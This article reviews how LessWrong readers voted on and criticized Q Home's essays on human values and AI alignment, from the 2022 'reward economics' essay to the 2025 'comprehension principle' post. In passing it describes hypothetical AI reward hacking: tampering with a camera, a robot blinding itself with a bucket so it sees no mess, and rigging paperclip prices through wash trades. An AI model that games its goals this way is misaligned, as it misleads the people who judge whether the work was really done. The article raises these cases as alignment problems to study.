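# How LessWrong readers received and criticized Q Home's essays

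## Q Home's posts and the votes and comments they drew

Q Home is the pseudonym of an independent writer who has posted essays on the forum LessWrong since 2022. The essays, most of them long and informal, deal with human values, human reasoning and AI alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend). The earlier ones range from vague concepts to the study of subjective experience, while those from 2025 are mostly about how an AI could come to have goals about real things. The public response consists mainly of votes and comments on the posts.

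LessWrong is a community blog and discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, founded in 2009. Its stated purpose is to help people reason and make decisions better. Yudkowsky's writing attracted many readers concerned about the dangers of AI, so posts on AI and mathematics are common. Users may write about almost anything, but moderators decide which posts go on the Frontpage, where every visitor sees them by default, and which remain personal blog posts that visitors have to look for.

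The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a hub for AI safety researchers. The two sites share user accounts, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong with an omega sign beside its title. These posts have a separate score for each site. Votes from users with Alignment Forum voting rights change both scores, while other users' votes change only the LessWrong score.

A few technical terms recur in the posts and replies. A world-model is an AI system's internal description of what exists and how it behaves. Environmental goals are goals about things in the world rather than the sensor readings that report them. For example, suppose someone asks an AI to protect a diamond that it watches through a camera. If the AI's goal is only about the camera's picture, it could succeed by tampering with the camera. To give it a goal about the diamond itself, its designers must solve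 ontology identification, which means finding the part of its world-model that corresponds to what people mean by "diamond". That is hard if the world-model contains only atoms and has no entry for "diamond".

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025) proposes that people by default care only about things they could easily optimize or comprehend. From this comprehension principle, Q Home derives a comprehensibility ordering, which ranks variables V1 to Vn from the easiest to the hardest to comprehend or optimize. Q Home hopes this will lead to a task-directed AGI, a general AI that carries out limited assigned tasks and does not pursue human values as a whole. The AGI should also be corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating people. The post leaves for later most of the work of defining the idea exactly enough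 to prove things about it or implement it.

### What a karma score measures

The score of a post or comment, called karma, is the sum of readers' weighted up and down votes. LessWrong asks users to vote up what they want to see more of and vote down what they want to see less of. Users with more karma have more heavily weighted votes, and anyone can cast a strong vote instead of an ordinary one. Since February 2020, an ordinary vote has counted for at most two points. A score of 8 might therefore come from eight newcomers, four established users, or a larger group whose votes partly cancelled out. Hovering over the score shows the number of votes, but voters can give their reasons only by commenting.

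An essay's score also depends on how many people see it. The homepage ranks recent posts by a formula that combines karma with age, so a post with few early votes sinks sooner and loses readers who might have voted for it later. A low or zero score can therefore mean that people disliked the essay or that hardly anyone opened it.

In 2022 LessWrong added a separate agree/disagree vote for comments, so a reader can mark a comment as both worth seeing and wrong.

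### Twenty posts, 2022 to 2025

The table lists Q Home's twenty latest posts as of February 2026, with figures from GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong. Comment counts include Q Home's own replies.

| Date | Title | Minutes | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Aug 2022 | Vague concepts, family resemblance and cluster properties | 7 | 18 | 8 |
| 27 Aug 2022 | Informal semantics and Orders | 26 | 14 | 10 |
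| 7 Sep 2022 | Can "Reward Economics" solve AI Alignment? | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| 12 Sep 2022 | Can you force a neural network to keep generalizing? | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 13 Sep 2022 | Ideas of the Gaps | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 17 Sep 2022 | Should AI learn human values, human norms or something else? | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 27 Sep 2022 | Probabilistic reasoning for description and experience | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 28 Sep 2022 | About Q Home | 1 | 11 | 4 |
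| 3 Oct 2022 | Statistics for objects with shared identities | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 11 Oct 2022 | What if human reasoning is anti-inductive? | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 Oct 2022 | The importance of studying subjective experience | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 16 Nov 2022 | Method of statements: an alternative to taboo | 41 | 7 | 0 |
| 22 Nov 2022 | Motivated Cognition and the Multiverse of Truth | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 20 Jan 2023 | Maybe you can learn exotic experiences via analytical thought | 15 | 2 | 6 |
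| 16 Mar 2023 | Three levels of exploration and intelligence | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 8 Jul 2023 | H5N1. Just how bad is the situation? | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| 22 Jan 2025 | Popular materials about environmental goals/agent foundations? People wanting to discuss such topics? | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 Feb 2025 | Half-baked idea: a straightforward method for learning environmental goals? | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| 18 Mar 2025 | Is Peano arithmetic trying to kill us? Do we care? | 2 | 17 | 2 |
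| 30 Apr 2025 | A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems? | 17 | 37 | 34 |

The fifteen posts from August 2022 to March 2023 scored between 0 and 18, with a median of 5. The four posts from 2025 scored 5, 16, 17 and 37. A one-minute question about bird flu, posted between these two periods, scored 16 but has little to do with the essays. Without a typical score for LessWrong posts from the same months, we can compare Q Home's posts only with each other.

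The April 2025 post's score is uncertain. A copy of its LessWrong page from autumn 2025 shows a 20-minute reading time and a score of 43, while the GreaterWrong listing shows a score of 37. The lower score could be due to later downvotes or an outdated copy on GreaterWrong. Either score is the highest by a wide margin.

Q Home's total karma in the same listing is 290. The twenty posts account for 190 of that, and the remaining 100 or so come from comments and any posts older than August 2022.

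Q Home's shorter posts tended to score higher, but it is unclear whether length put readers off. The ten posts that take seven minutes or less to read have a median score of 10.5, and the ten that take twelve minutes or more have a median of 5.5. Part of that gap comes from the short posts of 2025. Among the fifteen early posts, the six short ones have a median of 7.5 and the nine long ones a median of 4, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. The 41-minute "Method of statements" drew no comments, which fits the idea that readers gave up, yet the best-received post is also long. Two 26-minute essays posted exactly a month apart scored 14 and 0.

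Subject matter does not explain the scores any better. The three September 2022 posts with AI or neural networks in their titles scored 3, 2 and 5, well below the two August essays on concepts and meaning.

The pace of posting fits the figures somewhat better. Q Home published nine posts in the six and a half weeks from 7 September to 21 October 2022, with a median score of 4. The four posts of 2025 came out over more than three months. Readers may have tired of a new essay every few days, or the essays written at that speed may have been less finished, but we can't tell which from the votes.

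A few readers found some of Q Home's essays worth arguing with even though the essays scored low. "Can 'Reward Economics' solve AI Alignment?" has 3 points and 15 comments, and the post on neural networks has 2 points and 10 comments. "Motivated Cognition and the Multiverse of Truth" has 8 points and 16 comments, more comments than any other Q Home post before 2025. Some of these comments are Q Home's replies, so 15 comments may have come from only a few people.

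In the profile that accompanies the February 2026 listing, Q Home admits to "some worse posts before 2024" and attributes them to great uncertainty about how events might develop. A later version of the profile changes "worse" to "bad" and keeps the explanation. Sixteen of the twenty posts date from before 2024, and Q Home does not say which of them are meant. This judgement roughly matches the votes, but it does not concede the critics' points about vagueness, length and missing definitions, since the explanation concerns the circumstances in which the posts were written.

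### The 34 comments of April 2025

The April 2025 post has about a quarter of all the comments in the table. Q Home wrote 15 of its 34 comments, and six other people wrote the remaining 19.

| Commenter | Comments | Combined karma | First contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q Home | 15 | 33 | Replies to five of the six |
| TsviBT | 6 | 34 | Rejects the comprehension principle |
| Davidmanheim | 4 | 19 | Questions its justification |
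| TristanTrim | 4 | 10 | Asks about values that are simple to state but infinitely detailed |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | 3 | 11 | Suggests a mathematical tool |
| plex | 1 | 9 | Praises the idea, with a reservation |
| Charlie Steiner | 1 | 6 | Calls it interesting and raises two problems |

The highest-scoring comment, at 13 points, is TsviBT's first objection, which begins by calling the principle incorrect. Only TsviBT's comments have an agreement score other than zero, with three of them at 5, 3 and 2. None of Q Home's replies scored above 4 points on the ordinary scale. These scores are so small that a handful of voters could have produced them, and an agreement score of zero may just mean that nobody voted on agreement.

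The warmest response came from plex, who called the idea "pretty cool" and thought that this type of reasoning might lead to a critical insight, or might already be one. Plex placed the post "towards the upper tail of the distribution" of research by people plex did not already know. But plex also saw big challenges to the idea solving alignment, including that the restriction probably "bounds AI's power a lot". An AI limited to what people can easily comprehend may be unable to do much of what people want a powerful AI for. Q Home did not reply to the comment.

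Two of the six outside commenters said they had not finished the post. Gietelink Oldenziel had not read all of it but agreed with a general point, that many alignment agendas come down to very similar things. TristanTrim began by apologizing for not reading it in full, and later granted that Q Home could reasonably respond by telling TristanTrim to read it. Together they wrote 7 of the 19 outside comments. Their questions still had some value, and Gietelink Oldenziel's suggestion led to one of the more technical exchanges in the thread. But part of the discussion went into establishing what the post was about, and TristanTrim ended by apologizing for off-topic questions.

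After several rounds, TsviBT warned of having to drop out for lack of time and attributed the difficulty of interpreting Q Home's statements to "several background disagreements". None of the six wrote that the comprehension principle is true, though plex came closest to endorsing it, with a "maybe".

The Alignment Forum shows only 8 of the 34 comments on *A single principle related to many alignment subproblems*. These are TsviBT's first objection and most of the exchange in which Q Home responds to Davidmanheim's criticism. The site omits plex's praise and the two problems Charlie Steiner raised. In the autumn of 2025, the post's score among voters with Alignment Forum rights was 13.

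The discussion then stopped, and a copy of *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* from November 2026 has the same comments as a year earlier. Q Home went on writing on the "shortform" page, where LessWrong users collect brief notes. Two of these notes link back to that post, one from 11 May 2025 with 20 points and one from 7 August 2025 with 13. The May note scored higher than every full post in the table except the one it links to.

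In December 2025, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, linked to the April post. Its compilers went through every Alignment Forum post of the year, spent about two hours on each survey entry and arranged about 800 links. The link makes the post easier for other researchers to find, but it is weak evidence that anyone at Arb Research found the argument convincing.

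## Vague terms and shifting claims in the essays of 2022

Several readers of Q Home's 2022 essays complained that they could not tell what Q Home was claiming. This complaint can cover two faults. Sometimes a key term is undefined, so nobody can check whether an example fits it. At other times the author makes a bold claim, then defends a milder one when a critic objects. Defining the term fixes the first fault, but to fix the second, the author has to say which version of the claim the arguments support.

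### The one-cent paperclip

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns all the matter in the universe into them. On the shortform page, Q Home proposed a variant in which the paperclips must cost one cent in the human economy. The AI could no longer succeed by killing everyone, since that would destroy the economy. Q Home still expected things to go wrong, but in a funnier and more convoluted way.

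Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked how the AI would decide what costs one cent. If it goes by the latest sale, it could wipe out the market just after a paperclip sells for a cent, and no later sale could change the price. Destroying the market would even help the AI, because the market could no longer crash from oversupply. Gwern added a joke in which the last two survivors rig the price by building a hollow, paperclip-shaped home, selling it for exactly one cent in front of the AI's sensor, and then trading an ordinary paperclip for almost nothing. Presumably the AI would then have to build homes.

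Q Home answered that the price must come from an active market. This deals with the frozen price, since a market without sales is not active, but not with manipulation, monopoly or a market of two survivors, which Q Home said needed a separate post. Gwern then questioned what counts as active. If trading between computer programs counts, the AI can run programs that make wash trades, which are sham sales with the same party on both sides.

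Q Home distinguished unexpected solutions from nonsensical ones instead of trying to define "active market" more tightly. An unexpected solution is one that the person giving the order did not foresee, and it may be very good, while a nonsensical solution is one nobody could have been asking for. Q Home thought that an AI able to reason about reward systems should see that taking complete control of its own reward system is nonsensical, and that this would be easier to explain to an AI than the many particular reasons why monopolies are bad.

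If it worked, this distinction would rule out wash trades, monopolies and rigged markets. But an AI could understand that nobody wanted sham trades and still make them if its goal depended only on the price. Its designers would have to build the distinction into its goal, which requires knowing what makes a solution nonsensical. Complete control of the market clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether 60% control does.

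Q Home also asked whether gwern saw even a potential conceptual difference between this idea and the ordinary paperclip maximizer. Gwern said no, not without a lot more work. Markets, evolution, Bayesian inference and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks) are formally equivalent in so many ways that they may differ mostly in notation and emphasis. People have even designed AI systems that work internally as markets.

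In reply, Q Home distinguished what an AI tries to achieve from how it thinks. An AI that works like a market is different from one that looks for markets in the world and studies their properties. This is a good answer to the point about equivalences, which concern how a system computes, not its goals. Q Home also described the idea as "80%" about goals and "20%" about thinking, but these figures add nothing to the answer. The reply leaves part of gwern's "no" unanswered, because an ordinary paperclip maximizer also has a goal in the world, and adding a price to its instructions may just give it a different thing to maximize.

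### "Money systems"

Q Home developed the idea in *Can Reward Economics solve AI Alignment*, and admitted that the example given to gwern was probably bad. The new version drops the price of one cent and requires the AI to make paperclips that have the value of paperclips for humans. The AI must also learn a "money system", which Q Home describes as a system of meaningful trades. A paperclip can't be worth more than humanity, so an AI that kills everyone to make paperclips has misunderstood the system.

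Q Home applies this to known ways AI systems cheat. In one, a robot puts a bucket on its head so that it sees no mess. The value of the room then depends on whether the robot is wearing the bucket, and two identical robots could value the same room differently. Few money systems work like that, so the AI should reject the trick. In another, an AI keeps building houses although the number of houses never grows.

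One commenter pointed out that builders in a crowded city demolish old buildings to put up new ones on valuable land, so a rule against building and demolishing could forbid sensible work. The commenter also noted that gold bars are useless on a desert island, and that someone who can do every job better than everyone else does not need the market. An AI that behaves well only because it needs something from others can stop behaving well when that need ends.

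Q Home replied to the first point that different tasks assume different systems, and that the AI could ask a person when in doubt. Q Home answered the second by saying that "money systems" is just a metaphor, and that the essay already mentions money becoming worthless in a sealed basement. The objection about a self-sufficient AI loses its force if the AI isn't literally trading. But then the reader needs to know what the metaphor stands for, and this commenter could not restate the idea even after several replies. Another reader guessed that the idea was about pricing movements of information, and suggested cutting the essay to a half or a quarter of its length. Q Home said that the idea had no connection to abstract physics, but that "information movements" might be a way to formulate it.

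Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gave the most detailed criticism. Demski asked why the AI would not need to understand human values, given that the "proper value" of a thing seemed to mean its value to humans. Q Home answered that an AI could learn to keep certain properties of a system intact before it knew what people value, much as one can respect a person's autonomy before knowing what they want. Demski also thought that a money system rested on the same intuition as a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is, since both put a value on everything. The old problem of environmental goals, which are goals about things in the world, also remains, because people cannot give an AI perfect feedback about those things.

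Q Home then split the problem into two questions: how an AI would come to care about the properties of systems, and what we would gain if it did. Q Home claimed to know the answer to the second and hoped it would help with the first. Demski replied that the gains already sounded enormous, and that someone who hears of a quick way to make a billion dollars wants to know how it works, not why a billion dollars would be useful. Before discussing either question, Demski wanted to know what "reward economics" and "money system" meant, because Q Home had not really defined them.

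At the end of the same comment, Demski added that the meaning of a vague central term can change during an argument. Here the term might mean the money system itself, a desirable property that leads to such a system, or one that results from it. A question about how to achieve the thing can then become a question about why anyone would want it, without either side noticing. An undefined term can therefore cause a claim to shift even when nobody is retreating on purpose.

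Q Home answered that a definition "doesn't matter" for believing or disbelieving the idea, and that the idea was specific enough without one. Q Home instead offered a class of "X statements", which are about tasks and systems, apply outside human ethics, and are more numerous and more specific than statements about values. Someone who finds the idea too vague would have to deny that such statements resemble each other or have these properties.

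Demski asked whether the proposal differed from value learning, the existing approach in which an AI learns what people value from their feedback. The robot with the bucket does convey something of the idea without a definition, but the examples fit both approaches. Demski paraphrased the proposal as people's feedback steering the AI away from some glitches, and the AI learning to avoid whatever looks like a glitch. Q Home rejected this paraphrase because the AI's notion of a glitch may change as it becomes smarter, and because the rule can't be translated into human ethics. These objections set a condition on X statements, perhaps the clearest in the thread, but Q Home gave no way to find statements that meet it.

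Demski also doubted that an AI could derive rules about what it should do from facts about a system. The system's true laws would not restrict the AI's actions, since nothing can break them. If the AI learned regularities instead, it might mistake its own early habits for rules, or conclude that death and suffering are good because they are common. Q Home asked for a specific example of an AI mistaking its habits for rules and noted that the proposal allows human feedback. Feedback could correct such mistakes, but it would also make the proposal more like value learning.

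### Essays about concepts and meaning

The comments on two essays from August 2022 partly confirm this pattern. In *Informal semantics and Orders*, Q Home argues that every concept has many versions, and that people understand it by ranking these versions according to their goals and biases. Q Home says that thinking consists of merging such rankings, and expects the rule for merging them to be as simple as Bayes' rule, but has not found it. Q Home warns at the start that the idea will sound too vague.

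One commenter nevertheless summarized the essay in a sentence that Q Home agreed with: meaning, value and rationality are all cases of ranking possibilities, and the rules for merging the rankings are the key to alignment. But other readers wanted a working version of the idea. One suspected that the mathematical language felt right to Q Home but did nothing useful, and asked for a very short post with the mathematics and an example. Another recommended common terms such as sets and sequences, and a small example with numbers.

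Q Home supplied one but said it was probably oversimplified. It has three sets, A {9, 1}, B {5, −3} and C {4, 4}, whose order in the data is A, C, B.

| Rule | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest element | 9 | 5 | 4 | A, B, C |
| Add the elements | 10 | 2 | 8 | A, C, B |
| Add if that gives a bigger number, otherwise take the largest | 10 | 5 | 8 | A, C, B |

The last rule merges the other two and gives the right order. The example shows what "merging" could mean, but simple addition already gives the right order, so the merged rule adds nothing here. Q Home also chose the merged rule by hand. The general rule for merging, on which the whole theory depends, is still missing.

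When asked for mathematics, Q Home replied "I don't have a model" and said that the idea was meant to narrow down where to look for one. This is more modest than the essay's opening, where Q Home presents the idea as a way to "solve" human concepts, including values. But Q Home says openly in the essay that someone still has to find the model, so the reply is not clearly a retreat under criticism. Q Home also objected to a policy of "no math, no feedback", arguing that readers could at least compare the idea with rival theories. Readers could make that comparison, but it would not show whether the missing rule exists.

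"Vague concepts, family resemblance and cluster properties" begins by defining a vague concept as one that groups things that resemble each other in overlapping ways and has a specific meaning only in context. We can usually tell what someone means by "game" or "health", for example, but can't list everything the word covers. Q Home had used the term "vague concepts" in an earlier post, *Statistics for vague concepts and “Colors” of places*, which ranks imaginary places by the patterns of their details and asks readers for help turning the method into statistics. Q Home later added a comment there explaining the term and apologizing for not having made it clearer.

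By contrast, two commenters there responded to the idea without having to ask what its main term meant. One disagreed, arguing that concepts don't exist as stable units and that we should ask only what the use of a word reveals about the speaker. Q Home called this a false choice between fixed meanings and no concepts at all. The other built on the idea, using the definition to connect the essay with a sketch of concepts as decision-makers that act across many situations, but described that sketch as closer to fiction than to real theory. With so few comments, this is slight evidence that the definition helped.

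### Motivated cognition

Motivated cognition usually means believing something because one wants it to be true. In "Motivated Cognition and the Multiverse of Truth", Q Home sets aside "local wishful thinking", such as jumping off a cliff because one wants to fly, and defends a "global" kind that combines a person's most important wishes with the facts. Q Home proposes that this global kind has a serious chance of being a good way to find the truth. Q Home also claims that it is useful even if that is wrong, and that knowing how to apply it makes anyone about twice as smart, perceptive and understanding.

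Q Home compares becoming "twice as smart" to a clever person raised outside civilization discovering a computer, and later the Internet. The phrase does not mean a doubled IQ. A more general technique is supposed to raise the factor to four. Q Home proposes no way to measure these gains, so Q Home is only expressing enthusiasm with these numbers.

One of the essay's examples is the physicist Roger Penrose's theory of consciousness, which draws on quantum physics and on mathematical problems that no computer can solve. Q Home finds the theory hard to remember, and so suggests imagining the best possibility for humans that is consistent with today's physics, together with the best mathematical facts. Q Home writes that this "automatically" yields the theory.

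A critic answered that it does not, because the best facts for humans would be something like easy AI alignment, not an abstract result about computability. The critic argued that the method predicts little, since one must already know what Penrose cares about to arrive at his theory. The critic also objected that the essay shifts from claiming that motivated cognition produces true beliefs to the much weaker claim that some people use it and that we need to understand it to predict them. The critic compared this to a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a safer one when challenged.

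Q Home largely conceded the point about Penrose, saying that the theory was only a "local maximum of optimism", the most hopeful view within physics and mathematics, but that the trick still helped Q Home remember it. The claim that the trick aids memory needs much less support than the claim that it yields the theory automatically.

Another commenter partly sided with Q Home, arguing that Penrose's theory makes consciousness special, sets humans apart from machines and leaves room for free will, and that Penrose has been fairly open about wanting some of these things. The critic replied that even if brains could do what no computer can, scientists would describe this with equations and reproduce it in a laboratory, and the mystery would disappear. Penrose could still have these wishes even if his theory would not satisfy them. The commenter's reading is plausible, but it supports only the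 weaker claim that knowing people's wishes helps to explain their theories, and gives no reason to think the theories are true.

Q Home answered the charge of sliding between claims by saying that most parts of the essay explicitly describe how motivated cognition helps even if it is wrong, and that the stronger claims return later. This is a fair defence of the essay's structure. The parts on why the subject is interesting, on communication and on research all open with that qualification, and the case for motivated cognition as a route to truth comes mostly afterwards. But the part on communication also claims that motivated cognition can filter out false statements about science, because misconceptions are less interesting than the truth. This claim is about finding truth and would fail if the main thesis were wrong. The critic did not cite this passage, but it is a better example of the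 slide than the one about Penrose.

One reader could read reasonable and important ideas into the essay but found the presentation "quite sloppy" and finished it unsure what Q Home meant by motivated cognition. Another compared the essay to attempts to describe Zen and asked Q Home to explain the idea without using the term. Q Home answered that the usual understanding of motivated cognition is "motivation = truth", while the essay's version is "motivations + facts = truth". Q Home also listed several uses for it, such as choosing between definitions and filling gaps in informal arguments.

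That formula doesn't specify how to combine its elements. In the essay, Q Home rejects belief in God partly because the evidence against it is too strong, so evidence can outweigh a wish. Q Home also believes that most people are equally intelligent in some important way, partly because a world where they were not would be sad, but accepts that evidence could refute this. Readers lacked a rule for how much a wish should count when the evidence is unclear.

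One commenter asked whether all this was just instrumental rationality, choosing whatever best serves one's goals. On that reading, motivated cognition could be useful, but its usefulness would not show that it leads to true beliefs. Q Home replied by asking how instrumental rationality would model informal argument.

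## Do people care only about what they can comprehend?

Q Home's post of April 2025 gave readers something the 2022 essays had mostly lacked: a short claim with reasons that they could attack one at a time. By default, Q Home writes, people care only about variables they could in principle easily optimize or comprehend. A variable here is anything that can change, such as the position of a ball or the mood of a friend, and to optimize it is to push it towards a state one prefers. The argument for this comprehension principle has three steps:

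1. If something is too hard to optimize or comprehend, people could not have optimized or comprehended it in the past, so it could not have been part of their values.
2. New values grow out of old ones. When people start to care about something hard, they do so because it resembles something easier.
3. Hard things are therefore unlikely to be among people's current values, unless they have a connection to something simpler.

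Q Home supports the second step with examples. People care about complex notions of fairness because these resemble simpler ones, and about real strawberries because of how they look and taste. Prehistoric people already valued friendship, love and adventure, and Q Home thinks giant advances in technology since then haven't changed human values much.

The words "in principle" also matter. Cave people could easily control how many stone knives they had without knowing that the knives consisted of quantum waves. So the principle doesn't require people to know what a thing consists of.

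Q Home illustrates the principle with the video game Super Mario Bros. Mario's position changes slowly and smoothly and responds to simple button presses, so players are likely to care about it. They are less likely to care about a variable that links a pixel-precise event in one place to the exact position of an object somewhere else. They are least likely to care about the current value of a random-number generator, which jumps about and depends little on what the player does. (Q Home doubts that the real game has such a generator and asks readers to imagine one.) Players trying to finish as fast as possible may care a great deal about pixel-precise events, but only as a means to a fast time. The example also assumes a player who cares about playing normally, so it shows what the principle means without giving much evidence for it.

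### Friendship and fun

In the comments on Q Home's post, TsviBT objected that human values are "essentially provisional" and rely on pointers that nobody can fully dereference. In programming, dereferencing a pointer means following it to the thing it points at. People never fully comprehend a friend's mind, so a friend can always surprise them, and TsviBT considers this part of the point of friendship. Fun likewise points at novelty, which lies beyond what people already understand.

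This is an objection to the first step, because friendship is on Q Home's list of prehistoric values. If TsviBT is right, people have cared from the beginning about something they could not comprehend.

The terms come from TsviBT's earlier essays. In *Provisionality* (2023), TsviBT calls an idea provisional if a mind ought to treat it as open to revision, and essentially provisional if this stays true however much the mind corrects it. Some things grow more complex as the mind studying them grows, so the mind can never finish understanding them. Friendship seems to be one of them, since friends change in response to each other. TsviBT allows that preferences might be an exception, because a mind may hold them fixed. Five months later, in *Human wanting* (2023), TsviBT called human wanting provisional without making that exception, and concluded that people must be able to correct an AGI in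 every respect. Q Home also wants a correctable AGI, but hopes to get one because human values are comprehensible, whereas TsviBT thinks we need one because those values are not yet settled.

Q Home replied that people who seem to care about incomprehensible things really care about comprehensible properties of those things. It may be impossible to comprehend what it would take to put a random-number generator into a particular state, but anyone can want the generator to keep its current algorithm, whatever that is. Q Home thinks caring about a friend works similarly. In another example from the post, a doctor tells a patient who knows nothing about the body that something incomprehensible could kill them, and the patient still understands the part that matters, that they could die.

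The reply explains how someone can want a friend to stay alive and free without having a theory of the friend's mind. The comparison with a generator is less convincing, because a generator's algorithm stays the same while a friend's character develops. An AI that preserved a friend's present "algorithm" would spoil the friendship. Q Home could answer that people want their friends to develop freely, and that this wish is comprehensible too. But almost anything, however complex, has some property that is easy to describe. If caring about that property is enough, the principle still restricts how people think about the things they care about, but we can no longer use it to work out which things those are. That makes it a narrower claim than the one in the Mario example.

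TsviBT answered that Q Home was then talking about "short timescale implementations of values", not values themselves. TsviBT presumably meant that people may change their idea of a good friendship as they learn more, while still valuing friendship. Q Home thought this definition of "value" too demanding and compared it to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Q Home added that human comprehension limits even such values "to an important extent", but did not say how.

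TsviBT chose the demanding definition for safety reasons. TsviBT called it likely but controversial that an AI able to kill everyone would have to do a lot of truly novel thinking. If so, human values and corrigibility would have to keep their meaning when the AI's ideas of what exists change. *Human wanting* gives the example of caring about consciousness, which should survive a move from brains to computer chips.

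TsviBT also quoted from a fictional dialogue in TsviBT (2023), *A hermeneutic net for agency*. One character wants to train a system that reads facts out of an AI's internals. The other replies that this will work for the position of the cheese in a maze, which people can check, but not for ideas alien to humanity. Q Home answered that current human values are enough to express corrigibility. TsviBT asked how that could be, and Q Home did not reply to that comment.

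### Better food without chemistry

Davidmanheim quoted the first step and could not see why it would be true. For millennia people didn't understand food chemistry or the brain well enough to optimize taste directly, but they still improved food by picking what they liked, trying other foods, and passing on what worked.

Whether this refutes the first step depends on what the slash means in Q Home's phrase "optimize/comprehend". If a thing only has to be easy to optimize, food fits the claim, because people did optimize it by trial and error. If it must also be easy to comprehend, food may be a counterexample, because people have always cared about it and it is less clear that it meets that condition. Q Home's opening statement uses "or", but the post then treats the two kinds of ease as a single scale.

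In reply, Q Home separated three things a person might care about: the experience of taste, the particular chemicals that produce it, and keeping the existing connection between the two. Of the three, only caring about the chemicals might require knowing chemistry. Q Home also explained that a thing is easy to comprehend if it behaves in a simple way most of the time, even if nobody knows why it exists or what causes it.

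Q Home concedes that some judgements, such as whether a song is beautiful, depend on "inscrutable brain machinery". In an appendix to the post, Q Home admits that this contradicts the idea that a few simple properties can capture ease of comprehension, but argues that the idea can still hold. People remember experiences badly, enjoy very different ones, can't access each other's and have little control over their own. Q Home infers that respecting human values can't require much understanding of the machinery. But someone who can't remember exactly how a meal tasted may still care very much that the next one tastes good, and what tastes good depends on the machinery.

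The second difficulty Davidmanheim raised is that people's judgements of foods they have tried are a poor guide to what they would think of very different foods. The further an AI extrapolates from familiar cases, the more often it will guess wrong about what people want, and Davidmanheim regards this as a central problem of alignment.

Q Home replied that the proposal doesn't extrapolate values, and restated it as two claims. Claim A is that the human ability to comprehend and optimize things limits human values. Claim B is that the factors that make things easier or harder to comprehend are simple. If both hold, Q Home argued, people can "draw a box around human values" and tell an AI not to disturb the contents, even if the AI doesn't know which of the contents are values. This answers the worry about extrapolation well. But Davidmanheim replied that the food example was meant to show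 that claim A is false, and the box depends on claim A.

Q Home then defended claim A as a matter of logic, arguing that people "should be able to reason about" their values in order to pursue them, and should be able to consider a thing in order to form preferences about it. Davidmanheim accused Q Home of confusing "can" with "should", and agreed only that it would be ideal if people could reason about their values. Q Home probably meant "must", so this part of the exchange looks like a misunderstanding. But the food example still counts against the claim about reasoning, since people can pursue good food without being able to reason about what makes it taste good.

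Q Home also cited Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) as an argument that human values arose from limits on complexity, including limited brainpower. Yudkowsky's essay notes that before the twentieth century nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, the reproductive success of one's genes. This fits the principle, because people did not come to care about something they had no concept of. But according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Thou Art Godshatter*, the essay also explains why there is no reason to expect human values to be simple. Both could be true if people have many desires, each for something easy to grasp. Q Home's appendix also claims that the whole collection is "small" in some sense, because otherwise people could not reflect on their values. The summary gives no support for that claim.

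Davidmanheim argued that values are whatever people actually pursue when given the options, and that they may be neither stable nor coherent. On this view, people use the brain's machinery to judge what is in front of them and make up reasons afterwards. Q Home answered that human cognition produces these values, so its complexity must limit them, and asked, "Isn't that trivially true?" Q Home also suggested that the machinery of taste could count as part of our ability to comprehend, just as an oracle that solves certain problems could count as part of its owner's problem-solving ability.

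This last move deals with the food example by changing the definition of comprehension. If a feeling of pleasure counts as comprehension, people comprehend everything they enjoy. Q Home's other point against Davidmanheim is stronger. The search for delicious food depends only on some foods tasting better than others, and everyone knows that they do. Davidmanheim had given no example of a value that depends on the hidden workings of taste.

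### Wanting a different mind

TristanTrim accepted that people's present values might be simple and asked what those values could lead to. A very short equation produces the Mandelbrot set, a shape with endless fine detail. Human values might similarly be simple to state but place very exact demands on the world. Q Home replied that the post uses a different measure of simplicity from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing.

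TristanTrim then put the point more personally, arguing that someone dissatisfied with their own mind may want to improve it. With a better mind, they could have more detailed preferences and might want to improve it again. A person who now cares only about fairly simple things could therefore want to become someone who cares about "arbitrarily complicated variables".

This objection uses the argument's second step against its conclusion. Even if every new value resembles an older one, the argument doesn't limit how far a long chain of small changes can go. Q Home replied that the principle "only needs to be true for the current values" and did not want to dictate what anyone should care about. TristanTrim was not fully satisfied because of an intuition that wanting certain future preferences means already having them.

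Q Home can describe the wish for a better mind as a comprehensible wish with an incomprehensible result, as with the generator. But people already have this wish, so restricting the principle to current values doesn't remove it. The wish could also conflict with the rest of the proposal, which treats effects that only hard variables can explain as undesirable by default. Improving a brain would probably have many such effects, so the AI would need an exception. The post allows exceptions of this kind in its example of a robot that has to hack an enemy's cameras to steal stones. In a last comment, TristanTrim suggested that the idea might fail where people want a more articulate model of the world than they have, and Q Home did not reply.

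### The changing meaning of "comprehend"

Across the post and the replies, Q Home uses "comprehend" in at least three ways, and each of them rules out different things.

| Meaning of "comprehend" | Q Home's example | What people could not care about |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to consider a thing at all | Wanting a generator to keep its algorithm, whatever it is | Things nobody can refer to in any way |
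| Knowing how a thing normally behaves | A caveman's spear, which is a cloud of atoms | Things that normally behave erratically |
| Having brain machinery that judges a thing | Finding the Mona Lisa beautiful | Things that never affect anyone's feelings |

People can hardly have preferences about things they can't consider. But a player can consider both Mario's position and the generator's current value, so this doesn't explain why the player cares about only one of them. To explain that, Q Home has to define comprehension as knowing how a thing normally behaves, and under that definition the principle could be false.

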